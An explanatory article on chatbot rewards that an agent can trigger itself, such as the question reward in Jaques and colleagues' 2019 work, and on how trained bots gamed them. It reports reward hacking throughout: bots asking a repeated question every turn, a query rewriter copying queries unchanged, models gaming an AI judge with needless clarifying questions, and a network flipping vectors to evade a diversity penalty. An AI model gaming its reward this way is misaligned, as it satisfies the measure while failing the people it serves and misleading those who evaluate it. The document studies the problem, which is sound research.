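# Rewards an agent can trigger itself, and why they tend to be gamed

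## What is a reward that an agent can trigger itself?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does, then adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score is called the reward. Many rewards depend on how the world responds to the program's actions. For example, a robot might earn a point only once the door in front of it is open. The program can earn other rewards through its output alone, whatever happens afterwards. Training on such a reward gives the program an easy way to score highly that may have little to do with what its designers wanted.

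The clearest documented example is a reward given to chatbots for asking questions. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) used it as part of the reward when they trained bots for open-ended small talk in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. An utterance received 0.5 if it contained a question word (how, what, where, why, when or who) and another 0.5 if it contained a question mark.

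This reward is calculated separately for each utterance, up to a maximum of 1 per turn. Five questions in one utterance earn the same as one. "What?" earns the full amount, while "I know what you mean" earns 0.5 although it asks nothing, and "You like music?" earns only 0.5 although it is a real question. There is no cap across the conversation, so repeating the same question word for word on the next turn earns the reward again. The reward doesn't depend on the user's last message or on how the user answers.

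The designers used five kinds of reward. By their account, four depended on drawing a positive response from a human, while the fifth, the question reward, was "easily exploitable by the agent itself". They trained on it anyway, and bots with no separate constraint ended up asking a question every turn.

### Policies, returns and proxies

In the vocabulary of the field the program is an agent, and its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For these chatbots the policy is a neural network, the situation is the conversation so far, and an action is the choice of the next word from a vocabulary of 20,000. Training changes the network so that its choices bring in more reward over time. The quantity to maximise is therefore the return, the sum of all rewards from a given moment onwards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

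$$R_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Jaques and colleagues set γ to 0.5, so a reward one step further off counts for half. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that one step is one turn. A bot that asks a question on each of three turns then collects 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 from the question rule. A bot that asks one good question and spends the next two turns responding to the answer collects 1. (In the real system a step is a single word, so distant rewards shrink much faster than this.)

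The designers wanted a good conversation, but nobody has a formula for that, so they used measurable stand-ins, called proxy rewards. When an agent scores highly on the proxy but fails at the goal behind it, this is usually called reward hacking or specification gaming. *SAGE* (2025), a paper on models that rewrite search queries, describes a clear case. The model earned its reward when a search engine found the right documents for the rewritten query. Modern search engines already do well on the original wording, so the model quickly learned to copy the query unchanged.

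Many current systems take their reward from a reward model, a second neural network that has learned to predict human preferences. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes hacking in these systems as learning to score well with the reward model, or with human evaluators, at the expense of the true goal. Asking questions is still a common way to game the reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists stacked questions among the patterns that policies exploit, and *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports unnecessary clarifying questions among the ways a model gamed an AI judge.

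The word "intrinsic" causes confusion in this literature because it has two meanings, and neither is the same as "self-triggered". In the dialogue papers, an intrinsic reward is one that a program computes from the text of the conversation, without the user pressing a button or filling in a rating. In research on exploration, it is a bonus that the agent generates for itself when it meets something new or surprising. A reward for making the user laugh is intrinsic in the dialogue sense, but the bot cannot trigger it without the user.

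### Who controls the score

A better guide is a classification the same group made a year later. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) computed 30 candidate rewards and sorted them by whose behaviour each one measured. Bot rewards depend on the bot's own text, such as whether it asks a question. User rewards depend on what the user does, such as laughing. Interaction rewards measure how similar the bot's reply is to the user's message.

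Interaction rewards are hard to classify, which is why self-triggering is best treated as a matter of degree. If a user types "ok" to everything, the bot can still get the full question reward on every turn, but it gets no laughter reward. It could also score close to the maximum for similarity to the user's message by replying "ok", because it sees that message before it writes. In 2019 the designers counted similarity among the rewards that depend on a positive human response. They later moved it to a class of its own, which was an improvement, although they still described only the bot rewards as ones the model can optimise by itself.

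A workable definition is that a reward term is self-triggered to the extent that the agent can raise it while the user's behaviour stays fixed. Rewards for questions and reply length are the most self-triggered, and a reward for the user's laughter is the least. Similarity is much closer to questions and reply length than you would expect from its name.

A reward that the agent fully controls can work well if the behaviour it measures is roughly the behaviour the designers want. For example, if they want a bot to swear less, they can measure how often it swears. Problems arise when the measured output is a proxy for something else. In the 2019 reward, a question mark stood for attentive listening, but a bot can produce question marks without listening attentively.

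### The reward terms in learned chatbots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) had two virtual agents talk to each other, with no human in the training loop, and scored each utterance with three formulas. They wanted to fix the tendency of ordinary dialogue models to fall back on "I don't know" and get stuck in loops.

Their first term, ease of answering, penalises utterances that invite a dull reply. Li and colleagues wrote out a set S of eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea", and defined

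$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{N_S}\sum_{s \in S}\frac{1}{N_s}\log p_{\text{seq2seq}}(s \mid a)$$

Here *a* is the agent's utterance, N_S is the number of dull replies and N_s is the number of words in reply *s*. The probability comes from an ordinary dialogue model, separate from the policy in training. If that model typically gives each word of the dull replies a probability of one in ten, r₁ is about 2.3; at one in a hundred it is about 4.6. The agent earns the reward without anyone answering, by finding utterances after which that model gives a low probability to dull replies such as "I have no idea". This is a proxy for ease of answering, and apparently a decent one, since human judges later preferred the trained model on this point in 52 per cent of comparisons and its rival in 23 per cent.

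The second term, information flow, discourages an agent from repeating itself:

$$r_2 = -\log \cos(h_{p_i}, h_{p_{i+1}})$$

The two *h*'s are vectors, lists of numbers that represent two consecutive turns by the same agent, and the cosine measures how nearly they point the same way. At a cosine of 0.9 the reward is about 0.1, and at 0.1 it is about 2.3. The reward grows without limit as the cosine falls towards zero, so the agent can earn a large reward by changing the subject completely between its own turns.

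Semantic coherence, the third term, is the counterweight. Li and colleagues added it because a reply could otherwise score well while being ungrammatical or beside the point:

$$r_3 = \frac{1}{N_a}\log p_{\text{seq2seq}}(a \mid q_i, p_i) + \frac{1}{N_{q_i}}\log p^{\text{backward}}_{\text{seq2seq}}(q_i \mid a)$$

The first half measures how probable the utterance is after the previous two turns, *p* and *q*. The second half uses a reverse model to measure how well the partner's turn *q* can be predicted from the utterance alone. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so r₃ works as a penalty that shrinks as the reply fits better. It depends on the partner's words, but those are already fixed when the agent writes its reply. The total reward is 0.25 r₁ + 0.25 r₂ + 0.5 r₃. Li and colleagues acknowledged that hand-made rewards cannot cover everything that makes a conversation good, and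 that ideally the system would receive real rewards from humans.

The 2019 system of Jaques and colleagues was a step in that direction, since it learned from logs of real people talking to bots. Its reward was a weighted sum of seven terms. The question term had the largest weight, 0.157, followed by laughter at 0.153. The system measured laughter by counting the string "ha" in the user's reply. Read literally, that rule also counts the "ha" in "that", "have" and "happy", so a reward that depends on the user can be a crude proxy too. The other terms were the number of words the user typed, the user's sentiment, a shift in sentiment from negative to positive, similarity between the user's message and the reply, and the length of the conversation. The system measured sentiment with DeepMoji, a network that predicts which of 64 emojis would go with a piece of text.

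The terms come in different units, so their weights alone do not show how much each one matters. The question term can add at most 0.157 to an utterance's score. A ten-word answer from the user, at a weight of 0.148 per word, would add almost 1.5 if the raw counts went into the sum. For conversation length, utterance *n* in a conversation of N turns receives γ^(N−n) × N, so in a ten-turn conversation the second-to-last utterance gets 5 before weighting. Unlike these two terms, the question term is certain, because the bot can get the 0.157 on every turn without depending on the user.

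In 2020 Jaques and colleagues chose their reward terms more carefully. The chat interface had buttons for voting a reply up or down, and they looked for rewards that were higher in upvoted replies than in downvoted ones. They dropped conversation length because it failed this test. The new sum had eight terms and gave the bot much more control over its reward. In 2019 about 70 per cent of the weight was on what the user did, 14 per cent on similarity and 16 per cent on the bot's own questions. In 2020 the user's share was 20 per cent, similarity had 30 and the bot's own text had 50. The question reward kept a weight of 0.10, which is slightly odd, because the appendix lists only sentiment, laughter and two measures of repetition as bot rewards that track the votes.

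*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (Saleh, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) went further, using five rewards that don't depend on what the user does next. Its bot practised against a fixed copy of itself and was rewarded for positive sentiment, questions, avoiding repetition, similarity to the simulated user's words, and low toxicity, as scored by a classifier trained on 160,000 labelled comments. Each reward was standardised by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so the weights are easier to compare here. Repetition had a weight of 0.5 and questions 0.25, and 95 per cent of the total weight was on the bot's own text. The question rule was slightly stricter than the 2019 one because it required both a question word and a question mark, but the repetition penalty exempted question words, so a bot could open every turn with "what" without being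 penalised.

Researchers kept using such rewards after these early recurrent networks. In *Deep RL with Hierarchical Action Exploration for Dialogue Generation*, Cho, Takahashi and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, T5 and two other pretrained models on four rewards: reply length, questions, expressions of surprise, and distance from a list of dull replies. They identified questions using labels that human annotators had attached to the training dialogues, which avoids the mistakes of string matching. A reply of fewer than five tokens (words or pieces of words) scored -0.2, five to nine scored 0, ten to fourteen scored 0.2, and fifteen or more scored 0.5. They rewarded length because they took it as a sign of engagement. Jaques and colleagues had given the same reason for counting words in 2019, but they counted the user's words. Counting the bot's tokens instead lets the bot raise its own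 reward by writing longer replies, whether or not the user is interested.

The table sorts the terms by who controls them, with weights in brackets where the designers gave them.

| Reward term | Who used it | What the program measures | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Jaques and colleagues, 2019 (0.157); Jaques and colleagues, 2020 (0.10); Saleh and colleagues (0.25); Cho and colleagues | Question word, question mark or annotator's label | Agent |
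| Reply length | Cho and colleagues | Tokens in the bot's reply | Agent |
| Low repetition | Jaques and colleagues, 2020 (0.15 within an utterance, 0.15 across the conversation); Saleh and colleagues (0.5) | Words the bot has already used | Agent |
| Bot sentiment | Jaques and colleagues, 2020 (0.10); Saleh and colleagues (0.15) | Predicted emojis for the bot's text | Agent |
| Low toxicity | Saleh and colleagues (0.05) | Classifier's score for the bot's text | Agent |
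| Surprise; distance from dull replies | Cho and colleagues | Annotator's emotion label; similarity to a fixed list | Agent |
| Information flow | Li and colleagues (0.25) | Similarity of the agent's consecutive turns | Agent |
| Ease of answering | Li and colleagues (0.25) | A separate model's probability of a dull reply | Agent, by way of that model |
| Semantic coherence | Li and colleagues (0.5) | Fit between the utterance and the preceding turns | Mostly agent, which writes second |
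| Similarity to the user | Jaques and colleagues, 2019 (0.138); Jaques and colleagues, 2020 (0.15 for meaning, 0.15 for shared words); Saleh and colleagues (0.05) | Closeness of the reply to the user's message | Mostly agent, which writes second |
| User sentiment | Jaques and colleagues, 2019 (0.142, plus 0.142 for improvement); Jaques and colleagues, 2020 (0.10) | Predicted emojis for the user's text | User |
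| User laughter | Jaques and colleagues, 2019 (0.153); Jaques and colleagues, 2020 (0.10) | "ha" and, from 2020, strings such as "lol" | User |
| Words elicited | Jaques and colleagues, 2019 (0.148) | Words in the user's reply | User |
| Conversation length | Jaques and colleagues, 2019 (0.120) | Number of turns | Mostly user, who can leave |

Researchers disagree about whether adding such terms together helps. Saleh and colleagues argued that a sum of partly conflicting rewards is harder to exploit than any one of them. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that each extra component gives the policy something new to exploit. Both can be right, depending on whether the terms really conflict. A repetition penalty lowers the reward for asking the identical question every turn, but it does nothing against a bot that asks a different empty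 question each time.

### Why designers chose such terms

The designers knew that these rewards were crude, but had practical reasons for using them. First, searching for a question mark takes no annotators and almost no computing time. It also works on old data. Jaques and colleagues collected 14,232 pairs of user message and bot reply, and could then invent reward functions and score the whole collection with each one.

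How often a reward arrived mattered at least as much. The researchers asked users of the chat site to rate individual replies with buttons, but votes came in too rarely to train on well. The 2019 paper also calls laughter extremely rare. A learning algorithm that receives a reward once in fifty turns has little to learn from. The question rule, by contrast, returns a number for every utterance the bot produces.

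Both Li and colleagues and Saleh and colleagues trained their bots against other copies of a model, because conversations with real people are slow and expensive. A reward for the user's laughter would then only measure whether a copy of the bot types "haha". Rewards on the bot's own text avoid this problem because they measure the same thing whoever the partner is.

The designers' remaining reason came from psychology, and it bears more directly on whether the question reward was a sensible proxy. Jaques and colleagues called asking questions an important active listening skill and cited *Listening Competence in Initial Interactions I* (Bodie, St. Cyr and colleagues, 2012), which links questions to attentiveness, responsiveness and the management of a conversation. When participants ranked nineteen listening behaviours, 79 per cent of the rankings put "asks questions" in the top ten, the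 highest share for any behaviour. But the paper studied what people believe good listeners do. It did not test whether asking more questions improves a conversation.

Experiments on actual conversations give the idea only moderate support. In *The Relative Effectiveness of Active Listening in Initial Interactions*, 115 students talked to partners trained in one of three styles: active listening, giving advice, or simple acknowledgements such as "I see". Students felt more understood by the active listeners, but they were no more satisfied with the conversation than students who got advice, and only slightly more satisfied than those who got simple acknowledgements. Active listening in that experiment combined paraphrasing with questions "when appropriate", so the result cannot be credited to questions alone. A search for a question mark also doesn't check whether the question is appropriate.

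The most direct evidence for asking questions comes from a paper that the chatbot designers did not cite, *It Doesn't Hurt to Ask* (Huang, Yeomans and colleagues, 2017). It found that speed daters who asked more follow-up questions were more likely to get a second date. *Question Asking as a Dyadic Behavior*, a critique, reanalysed the speed-dating data and reached different conclusions, while *Correction to "It doesn't hurt to ask"* reports that an independent audit found minor errors but upheld the paper's findings. A newer study, *High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers*, similarly found that people who asked more follow-up questions had partners who replied faster, although this correlation doesn't show which came first.

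A follow-up question takes up something the other person has just mentioned, so a program can recognise one only by comparing the question with the previous message. Huang and colleagues had to train a separate language-processing algorithm to detect them. The 2019 reward makes no such comparison, so it gives 1 to both "What happened after you moved?" and "What is your favourite colour?", even if the user has just said that they moved house to escape a flood.

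## What did chatbots do when they were rewarded for asking questions?

The first bots trained on this reward learned from 14,232 exchanges that Jaques and colleagues had already logged for their 2019 study. The new bots talked to nobody until training was over. Researchers call this offline or batch learning. It lets a team inspect a bot before the public uses it, which matters because strangers can teach a chatbot to be abusive. But during training, the bot can't try out a reply and see how a person reacts.

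The learning method was Q-learning. A network estimates, for the conversation so far and each possible next word, how much reward will follow if the bot chooses that word. Training pulls each estimate, called Q, towards a target:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

Here *s* is the conversation so far and *a* is the chosen word. The last term is the discounted value of the next word that currently looks best. The network started as a language model trained on human conversations, so at first it wrote plausible English. In the plain version of the method, called Batch Q, nothing in the training kept its English plausible. After training, 90 crowdworkers chatted with the bots and rated them.

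Batch Q asked a question on every turn, and every reply reached the 30-token limit. In the published sample, a user says hello and gets a reply that starts "where did you get??" and rambles through several more fragments. The next reply starts "where did you say to me?" and tells the user "you are so good" twice. Both replies receive the full question reward.

A bot that gamed the rule efficiently would type only "what?". Batch Q was also trained on all seven reward terms, and the question term carried only about 16 per cent of the weight. Some other terms could favour questions as well, because a question tends to draw an answer and the bot was rewarded for every word the user typed. The designers blamed the question term, which is the most natural reading of the sample, but this experiment can't separate its effect from those of the other terms.

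### Why were the replies so long?

None of the published reward terms rewards the bot for the length of its own reply. A longer reply has more room to flatter the user and repeat their words, which might raise the user sentiment and similarity terms, but that hardly explains why the bot used all 30 tokens every time.

One possible cause is that the bot overestimated the value of carrying on. The formula above takes the maximum over a vocabulary of 20,000 words, and the maximum of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose every next word has the same true value, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 20,000 estimates will then be about 0.4 above the true value, and the update passes half of that error back to the previous word. An agent that can experiment will choose the overrated word, get less than it expected and lower its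 estimate, but an offline agent never gets this correction.

The bot ends a reply by choosing a stop symbol over thousands of words that would continue it. Every reply in the logs ends with that symbol, so the network has plenty of data on the value of stopping. It has almost no data on most other words in most contexts, and its estimates for those words are the most likely to be far too high. The highest estimate would then usually belong to a word that continues the reply. This is an inference from how the method works; the team did not measure it.

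One of the team's own results counts slightly against the over-estimation explanation. To reduce over-estimation, they computed the future value five times with random parts of the network switched off and kept the lowest answer. This made no clear difference to how people rated the bot. In 2019 the total rating was 11.07 with the remedy and 11.91 without it, and in a second study in 2020 it was 9.38 with the remedy and 8.70 without. However, five samples may have been too few to fix the problem, and ratings are only indirect evidence about length.

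In the 2020 paper, Jaques and colleagues use one sample conversation to illustrate two faults. They describe it in the caption as a bot exploiting the question reward, and in the main text as extrapolation error, in which the network assigns arbitrary values to phrases that never occurred in its data. Both descriptions are probably right, since the reward explains why the replies contain questions and extrapolation error explains why the questions make no sense.

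### The second offline study

The 2020 study repeated the experiment with about three times as much data. By then the team had trained more than 40 chatbots of different designs for people to talk to, and had collected 46,061 message-reply pairs. They kept 45,179 after removing profanities, one-character replies and invalid input. This time 80 crowdworkers gave 600 ratings, each after at least six turns with a bot. The workers scored each bot from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, for a total of 5 to 35.

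In the 2020 ratings, Batch Q came last of six bots with 8.70. The language model it started from scored 16.03, so on this measure reinforcement learning had made the bot much worse. The pattern was the same in 2019, when Batch Q scored 11.91 and a comparable starting model scored 18.59. In both studies, bots that were penalised for drifting away from human text scored in between. Bad luck in choosing when to stop training probably doesn't explain the 2020 result, because the team tried three stopping points for each bot and kept the one they liked best after chatting with it.

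Batch Q averaged 1.15 for diversity over 40 ratings on a scale that starts at 1, so at least 34 of those ratings were the lowest possible. Yet the 2020 reward put 30 per cent of its weight on avoiding repetition and only 10 per cent on questions. Part of the reason may be how the program counted repetition. It ignored stop words, which are very common words such as "you", "to" and "so". The bot's sample replies from 2019 consist largely of such words, and a bot that writes like this can repeat itself with little penalty.

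The 2020 study is weaker evidence about questions in particular, because it adds only the ratings and reprints the 2019 conversation as its example of a bot asking only questions.

### Training on the question reward alone

Saleh and colleagues ran a cleaner test, because they also trained bots on one reward at a time. They began with a recurrent network trained on 109,000 conversations from a Reddit forum for casual chat. Each practice conversation opened with a random sentence from the training data, and then the bot and a fixed copy of it took three turns each. They kept the conversations short because longer ones tended to degenerate and go off topic.

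The team compared two ways of learning. REINFORCE, a basic method, makes each sampled word more probable in proportion to the reward that followed. The team's own method, VHRL, does this too, but it also adjusts how the network plans each reply. Before writing a reply, the network draws a vector of 600 numbers that represents the whole of it, and VHRL makes vectors that led to high rewards more probable. Combining the two methods with five rewards gave ten bots. Crowdworkers talked to each bot for at least three turns and rated its quality, fluency, diversity and contingency (how far its replies depended on what the user had said).

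The chatbot trained with REINFORCE earned more of the question reward than the one trained with VHRL. It learned "a single, repeated question", which got the reward on every turn. This shortcut is easier to learn with word-level training, as in REINFORCE, than with utterance-level training, as in VHRL. Crowdworkers strongly preferred the VHRL chatbot.

| Reward used in training | REINFORCE: total rating | REINFORCE: diversity | REINFORCE: chat length | VHRL: total rating | VHRL: diversity | VHRL: chat length |
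|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the user | 12.10 | 3.86 | 12.36 | 11.14 | 3.67 | 11.56 |
| Positive sentiment | 12.43 | 3.90 | 11.02 | 12.28 | 4.32 | 11.12 |
| Low toxicity | 11.98 | 4.06 | 10.74 | 12.82 | 4.34 | 11.32 |
| Low repetition | 11.92 | 4.28 | 11.52 | 13.12 | 4.41 | 10.66 |
| Questions | 9.80 | 2.45 | 12.98 | 14.14 | 4.47 | 11.68 |

The worst of the ten bots, which scored 9.80, and the best, which scored 14.14, were both trained with the question reward. They also started from the same network, so the reward rule alone did not determine whether a bot became a good conversation partner.

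These totals are supposed to be the sums of the four ratings, but each is between 1.2 and 1.6 points too low. The published ratings add up to 11.23 for the REINFORCE question bot and 15.48 for the VHRL one. Those are still the lowest and highest of the ten, and the gap between them is almost the same, so the error doesn't affect the main finding.

The missing confidence intervals are a bigger concern. In the 2020 offline study, which had 40 ratings per bot, the 95 per cent intervals extended one to two points either side of most totals. If the uncertainty here was roughly similar, the gap of more than four points between the two question bots is probably real, but the VHRL question bot's one-point lead over the VHRL bot trained against repetition could easily be chance.

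The effect of the question reward is clearest in the diversity scores. The question bot scored 2.45 for diversity, while the other four REINFORCE bots scored between 3.86 and 4.28. All five had the same starting network and training method, so the difference very likely comes from the reward. The question bot's fluency score was 4.08, which is normal for this group. Batch Q had asked its questions in broken English, but this bot repeated well-formed ones, so a bot can game the reward and still write fluently.

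In a sample conversation, the winning bot also pays little attention to the user's answers. It asks what the user does for fun. The user says that they like reading books, and it replies "what do you like to do in your life?", which is nearly the same question. Two turns later it asks about music. All three questions earn the full reward, although the last two ignore what the user said about books. The bot does vary its wording, and it once makes a remark instead of asking a question. That seems to have been enough for the crowdworkers, who were comparing it with other small recurrent networks from 2019.

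### The worst bot had the longest chats

Of the bots in the comparison, users rated the REINFORCE question bot lowest but talked to it longest. Their chats with it had an average length of 12.98, although they could leave after three turns.

Researchers often treat chat length as a sign of engagement. Jaques and colleagues included conversation length in the 2019 reward for that reason. Saleh and colleagues interpret the average chat length of 12.84 for a bot trained on all five rewards as a sign that users were more interested. But the bot that repeated a single question had even longer chats, so the same reasoning would imply that its users were more interested still.

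Across the ten bots, the correlation between total rating and chat length is about −0.56, but it is close to zero without the one bad bot. Ten bots are too few to establish that longer chats are a bad sign, but there is no evidence here that they are a good sign.

The most likely explanation is that users feel more inclined to reply to a question than to a statement like "i'm excited!" Some may also have carried on to see whether the bot would ever say anything else. Both explanations are guesses, because nobody asked the users why they continued. If the first is right, a bot can lengthen a conversation just by asking questions, so a reward for conversation length is easier for the bot to trigger itself than it looks.

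### Do bots need a question reward to repeat questions?

Dialogue models of this period repeated themselves even without a reward. Saleh and colleagues also tested a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that had learned only by imitating the Reddit conversations. In their sample, it asks "what kind of stuff do you listen to?" two turns in a row, even though the user has answered in between. Someone who saw only that conversation might well conclude that the bot was gaming a reward for asking questions.

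Better evidence comes from bots that were paid for something else. Murahari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Generative Visual Dialog by Answering Diverse Questions*, studied a guessing game for two bots. The answering bot can see a picture. The questioning bot gets only a one-line description of it, and has ten rounds of questions to work out what the picture looks like. After each round it predicts a list of numbers that represents the picture, and both bots receive

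$$r_t = \lVert y - \hat{y}_{t-1} \rVert^2 - \lVert y - \hat{y}_t \rVert^2$$

where *y* is the true list and *ŷ* is the prediction. The reward is positive if the latest exchange brought the guess closer to the truth. A repeated question normally gets the same answer, which contains no new information, so nothing in this reward favours repetition.

The questioning bot still repeated itself, asking only 6.70 different questions on average over ten rounds. The average was 6.57 before reinforcement learning, when the bot had only imitated human questions, so the repetition predated the reward, which did almost nothing to reduce it. Murahari and colleagues traced the repetition to the network's internal summary of the dialogue, which changed so little between rounds that the network produced the same question again. Their use of beam search may also have contributed, because it looks for the most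 probable sentence and so tends to favour stock questions.

The researchers first tried to make the questions more varied by penalising the network when its summaries of two consecutive rounds, which are vectors, pointed in similar directions. This penalty is close to the information flow reward that Li and colleagues had used in 2016. The network gamed it by learning to flip the vector's direction every round, and the bot then repeated its questions in alternate rounds. The penalty applied only to the vectors, which users never see, so the network could avoid it without asking more varied questions.

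The final version instead rewards a difference in the lengths of the two vectors. With this reward, the bot asked 7.45 different questions on average after imitation alone and 8.19 after reinforcement learning. It still repeated a question from two rounds earlier about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for the ordinary imitation-trained bot. Human judges found the new dialogues more consistent, fluent and detailed.

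To show that a bot is gaming its reward, researchers have to compare it with the model it started from, or with one trained in the same way on a different reward, because a repeated question is not enough evidence on its own. Saleh and colleagues made the second comparison, so their REINFORCE bot is better evidence than the Batch Q transcript. The starting model probably already tended to repeat itself, and the question reward strengthened that tendency.

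Newer models can also ask needless questions without being rewarded for asking. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested a language model on conversations in which a user refers to an object, sometimes ambiguously. Before any training on the task, the model asked a question in 51.9 per cent of the cases that needed none, and failed to ask one in 73.9 per cent of the ambiguous cases. Most of its questions were offers to add something to the cart or to help with something else. It had this habit before the experiment rewarded it for anything. Training can also create such habits without a reward for questions. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, the models that gamed an AI judge with needless clarifying questions also repeated recent turns word for word.

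### What happens when the answer has to be useful?

More recent designs reward a chatbot for what it learns about the user rather than for the form of its questions. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which Jaques co-authored, a bot teaches a student or recommends exercise, and each user has hidden traits such as a learning style or an injury. After every exchange, the bot is rewarded according to how much its prediction of those traits has improved. An empty question earns little or no reward because the answer is uninformative. The bot learned more about its users than one trained without this reward, although the users were simulated by another language model.

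Asking a question every time also makes a chatbot worse at tasks when most requests are already clear. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tested this on questions about financial tables, of which only 16 per cent were ambiguous. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct ones. The same model scored 0.312 when it answered straight away and 0.177 when they forced it to ask for clarification first. On a different set of questions, 79 per cent of them ambiguous, asking first did slightly better, getting 7.6 per cent of answers exactly right compared with 5.8 per cent for answering directly.

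Their own system, CIGAsk, has one reward for how useful a question is and another for whether it was needed. To measure usefulness, a fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the user's reply in view and once with the reply removed:

$$\mathrm{IG}_t = \log P(y^* \mid \text{conversation}) - \log P(y^* \mid \text{conversation without the reply})$$

Here *y*\* is the correct answer. The gain is about 0.69 if the user's reply doubles the probability of *y*\*, and zero if the reply leaves that probability unchanged. The copy stays fixed so that the bot cannot raise its score by changing the model that measures the gain.

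The second reward gives the bot 0.3 for asking at least one question when the query is ambiguous. It subtracts 0.3 if the bot doesn't ask about an ambiguous query or asks about a clear one. On ambiguous queries, the bot earns the 0.3 whatever its question says, so this part of the reward is partly self-triggered. But the bot can earn it only once per conversation, so asking again adds nothing to this part.

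Before reinforcement learning, this model never asked for clarification. Afterwards, the larger version asked on 87 per cent of the ambiguous financial queries, and its answers scored 0.795. It also asked on 26 per cent of the clear queries, despite the penalty.

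## Why does training settle on the easiest way to earn the reward?

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by comparing what different actions earn. The comparison takes little data when an action earns the same amount every time, and a lot when the reward is rare or depends on someone else. A bot rewarded for both asking questions and making people laugh can therefore learn to ask questions long before it learns what makes people laugh, even if its designers value both equally.

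### A bot with two choices

Saleh and colleagues trained their repetitive question bot with REINFORCE, which changes the policy's parameters θ after each action:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, R\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here η is the step size and R is the return that followed the action. Moving θ in the direction given by the last factor makes action *a* more probable in situation *s*. A large return makes the action much more probable, and a return of zero changes nothing.

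Imagine a bot that has one choice on each turn: it asks a question with probability p, or it makes a remark. A single number θ, called a logit, sets this probability through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The derivative of the log-probability is 1 − p for a question and −p for a remark. Weighting each by how often the bot takes that action gives the gradient of the expected reward:

$$p(1-p)\,r_{\text{question}} - (1-p)\,p\,r_{\text{remark}} = p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{question}} - r_{\text{remark}})$$

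Suppose the bot starts with p = 0.3. At the 2019 weight, a full question earns 0.157 more than a remark, so the gradient is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.157, or about 0.033.

Now suppose the choice is between a friendlier style and a flat one, with p again starting at 0.3, and the friendlier style raises the chance of user laughter from 1 per cent to 2 per cent (illustrative rates). The weight on laughter was 0.153, so the friendlier style earns 0.00153 more reward on average. Its gradient is about 0.0003, a hundredth of the gradient for questions. With a step size of 1, the average update would take p from 0.3 to 0.9 in about 110 steps for questions and about 11,000 for friendliness.

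These are averages, and the real updates are noisy. One question and one remark are enough to show which of them earns the question reward. Laughter is much harder to measure. With n samples of each style, the standard error of the difference in laughter rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.02 \times 0.98}{n}}$$

The true difference of 0.01 is twice this standard error when n is about 1,200. The 14,232 exchanges in the 2019 log would be enough to compare two common styles this way, but not the many kinds of reply that might make someone laugh.

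Giving laughter a bigger weight doesn't solve this. Multiplying the laughter reward by 100 would make the two gradients about equal, but it would also multiply the noise by 100, and the bot would still need 1,200 samples of each style. Standardising the rewards, as Saleh and colleagues did, would reduce the ratio between the gradients in this example from about 100 to about 25, but the bot would need just as many samples.

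The factor p(1 − p) also makes the habit hard to undo. It is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. At p = 0.999 it is 210 times smaller than at p = 0.3, so if the designers then penalised questions, the bot's behaviour would hardly change at first.

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) derives the same factor and compares it with supervised learning, where each example includes the correct action and the factor is just 1 − p. Reinforcement learning has the extra p because the policy can learn only from actions it takes. If a bot gives a thoughtful reply once in a thousand turns, it learns to give such replies about a thousand times more slowly than it would from human examples.

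### Rare and delayed rewards

The two-choice bot is a special case of a more general result. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the reward hardly varies across the answers the model is likely to give. This holds even if all those answers are bad. The size of the expected gradient is at most a constant times the reward's standard deviation raised to the power 2/3.

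For a reward that depends on a user, the theorem's upper limit on the gradient depends on how much the average reward differs from one reply to another. In the example above, the standard deviation of this average, before weighting, is 0.46 for questions and 0.005 for laughter. A small standard deviation guarantees a small gradient, but because the theorem gives only an upper limit, the gradient can also be small when the standard deviation is large.

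Razin and colleagues also found this problem in practice. In three of the seven text datasets they examined, the starting model's rewards were low and barely varied on many prompts, and reinforcement learning did little to improve the answers to those prompts. They used Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales each update, but it rescales the whole batch together, so the prompts with varied rewards still determined most of the update.

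Delay weakens a reward further. Jaques and colleagues (2019) used a per-word discount of 0.5, so a reward ten words later counted for 0.5¹⁰, about a thousandth of its value. If an empty question bores the user, their next message may show some of that boredom and lower the reward for that question. But if they lose interest only after the first few questions, this barely lowers the reward credited to those questions.

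### Why one reward can take over a sum

If one reward in a sum varies much more than the others, the others may not stop it from dominating training. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues showed this in *MO-GRPO* (2025) for GRPO, a method related to REINFORCE and common in training language models. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt. It computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines how much more or less probable the answer becomes.

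If the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has little effect on the update.

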